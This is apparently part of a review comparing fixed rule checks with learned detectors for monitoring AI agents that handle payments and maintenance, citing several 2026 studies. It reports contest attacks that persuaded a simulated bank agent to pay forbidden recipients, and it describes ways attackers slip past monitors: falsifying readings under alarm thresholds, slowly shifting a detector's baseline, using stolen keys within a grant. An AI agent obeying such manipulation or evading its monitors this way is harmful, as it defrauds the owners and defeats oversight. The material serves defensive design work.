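*ConfGuard* (2026) makes a strong argument for fixed checks. It describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor compares sensor readings with what the machine's physics allows, so its designers can calculate how far an attacker could falsify a reading without triggering an alarm. They argue that a learned detector offers no comparable limit, because its sensitivity depends on its training data and is unrelated to the cost of a mistake. The operator can tighten ConfGuard's limit by referring more normal decisions to a person. In one configuration, referring 5% of them added $1.33 to the average cost of a decision.

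Payments offer a similar choice. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) reports a simulated test in which the register of used mandates mentioned earlier stopped every replay. The register works without estimating how suspicious a payment looks, as long as every part of the system uses the same up-to-date version. The paper presents the check as an addition to fraud detection, not a replacement for it.

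*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a payment check against attacks written by people. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, contestants tried to persuade a simulated bank's AI agent to pay someone it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 language models, with and without a program that compared each recipient with a permitted list. At the three contest levels that used such lists, the agents paid forbidden recipients in 140 of 76,842 trials without the program and in none of 69,297 with it. The program also allowed 25,370 payments to permitted recipients without checking whether the payments were needed. Uchibeke works for the company that developed the program.

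That last result is the main argument for learned detectors. Someone has to write each fixed rule, and an attacker can look for harm that no rule covers. Srivastava and Paul give the example of a genuine seller who delivers the right service but charges 30% above its listed price. A check on the seller's identity would not catch the overcharge. In ReguSim, the trained detector also did much better than fixed rules at recognising manipulation spread over several trades.

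However, learned detectors may also miss attacks that the rules don't cover. Srivastava and Paul tested 20 kinds of fraud with detectors whose thresholds were based only on legitimate traffic. The detectors flagged 6.5% of legitimate sessions and did no better than chance on eight kinds of fraud. They caught only 3% of overcharges, because legitimate prices also vary. Catching more would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. Srivastava and Paul work for the company that built the detectors, so they had little reason to understate the results.

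### The same four cases

| Case | Fixed check | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | Catches it if the authorisation names the payee | Usually misses it |
| Slow leak | Catches it once the running total is large enough | Usually misses it if each session looks normal |
| Stolen key used normally | Catches uses that match no authorised request | Has nothing unusual to detect |
| New legitimate task | Allows it once the owner has granted it | Often raises a false alarm |

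The two approaches differ most when the payee is wrong. A fixed check that compares the payee with the authorisation is exact. Srivastava and Paul's detectors caught 6% of substituted payees and flagged about the same share of legitimate sessions. Zavrak's detector was also weak on changes this small. But the fixed check fails if a false web page has led the owner to authorise the thief's account, because the payment then matches the authorisation.

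A running total can reveal a slow loss, such as the earlier example of $5 a day, even if no single session looks unusual. A learned detector could also track long-term totals, but a patient thief can gradually change what the detector classifies as normal. If the money leaves through slightly inflated prices that the owner has approved, the accounts balance and both methods will probably miss it.

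The use of a stolen key is hard to detect from behaviour alone. Comparing the provider's log with the gateway's can still expose the thief, unless the thief controls worker B and stays within B's grant. In that case, only judging the purpose of each request could help. AlignmentCheck does this, but it also flagged 4% to 31% of legitimate runs in Abbasi and colleagues' tests.

A detector should not raise a false alarm when an agent takes on a new legitimate task. When the shop starts buying video, a balance check works as before, and the coverage rule requires only an authorisation for each purchase. The owner has to extend the grant first, or the gateway will block the work. A learned detector needs no new grant, but if the task uses unfamiliar tools, its false-alarm rate may rise as steeply as it did in Abbasi and colleagues' tests.

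### Where to apply a learned detector

An owner who uses both approaches has to decide which sessions the detector should examine. Suppose fixed checks have already caught nine out of ten hijacked sessions. Only about one in 100,000 of the remaining sessions is hijacked, so the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would now raise about 1,100 false alarms for each true one.

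The detector is more useful on sessions that already look suspicious for another reason. Suppose a balance check finds unexplained differences in a group of sessions, and past investigations suggest that one in ten of them is hijacked. With the same error rates, 91% of the detector's alarms in this group would be real. The actual figure would probably be lower, because legitimate sessions with billing errors may look stranger than ordinary ones. The owner could measure the false-alarm rate on past billing errors, then use the detector's scores to decide which differences to investigate first.
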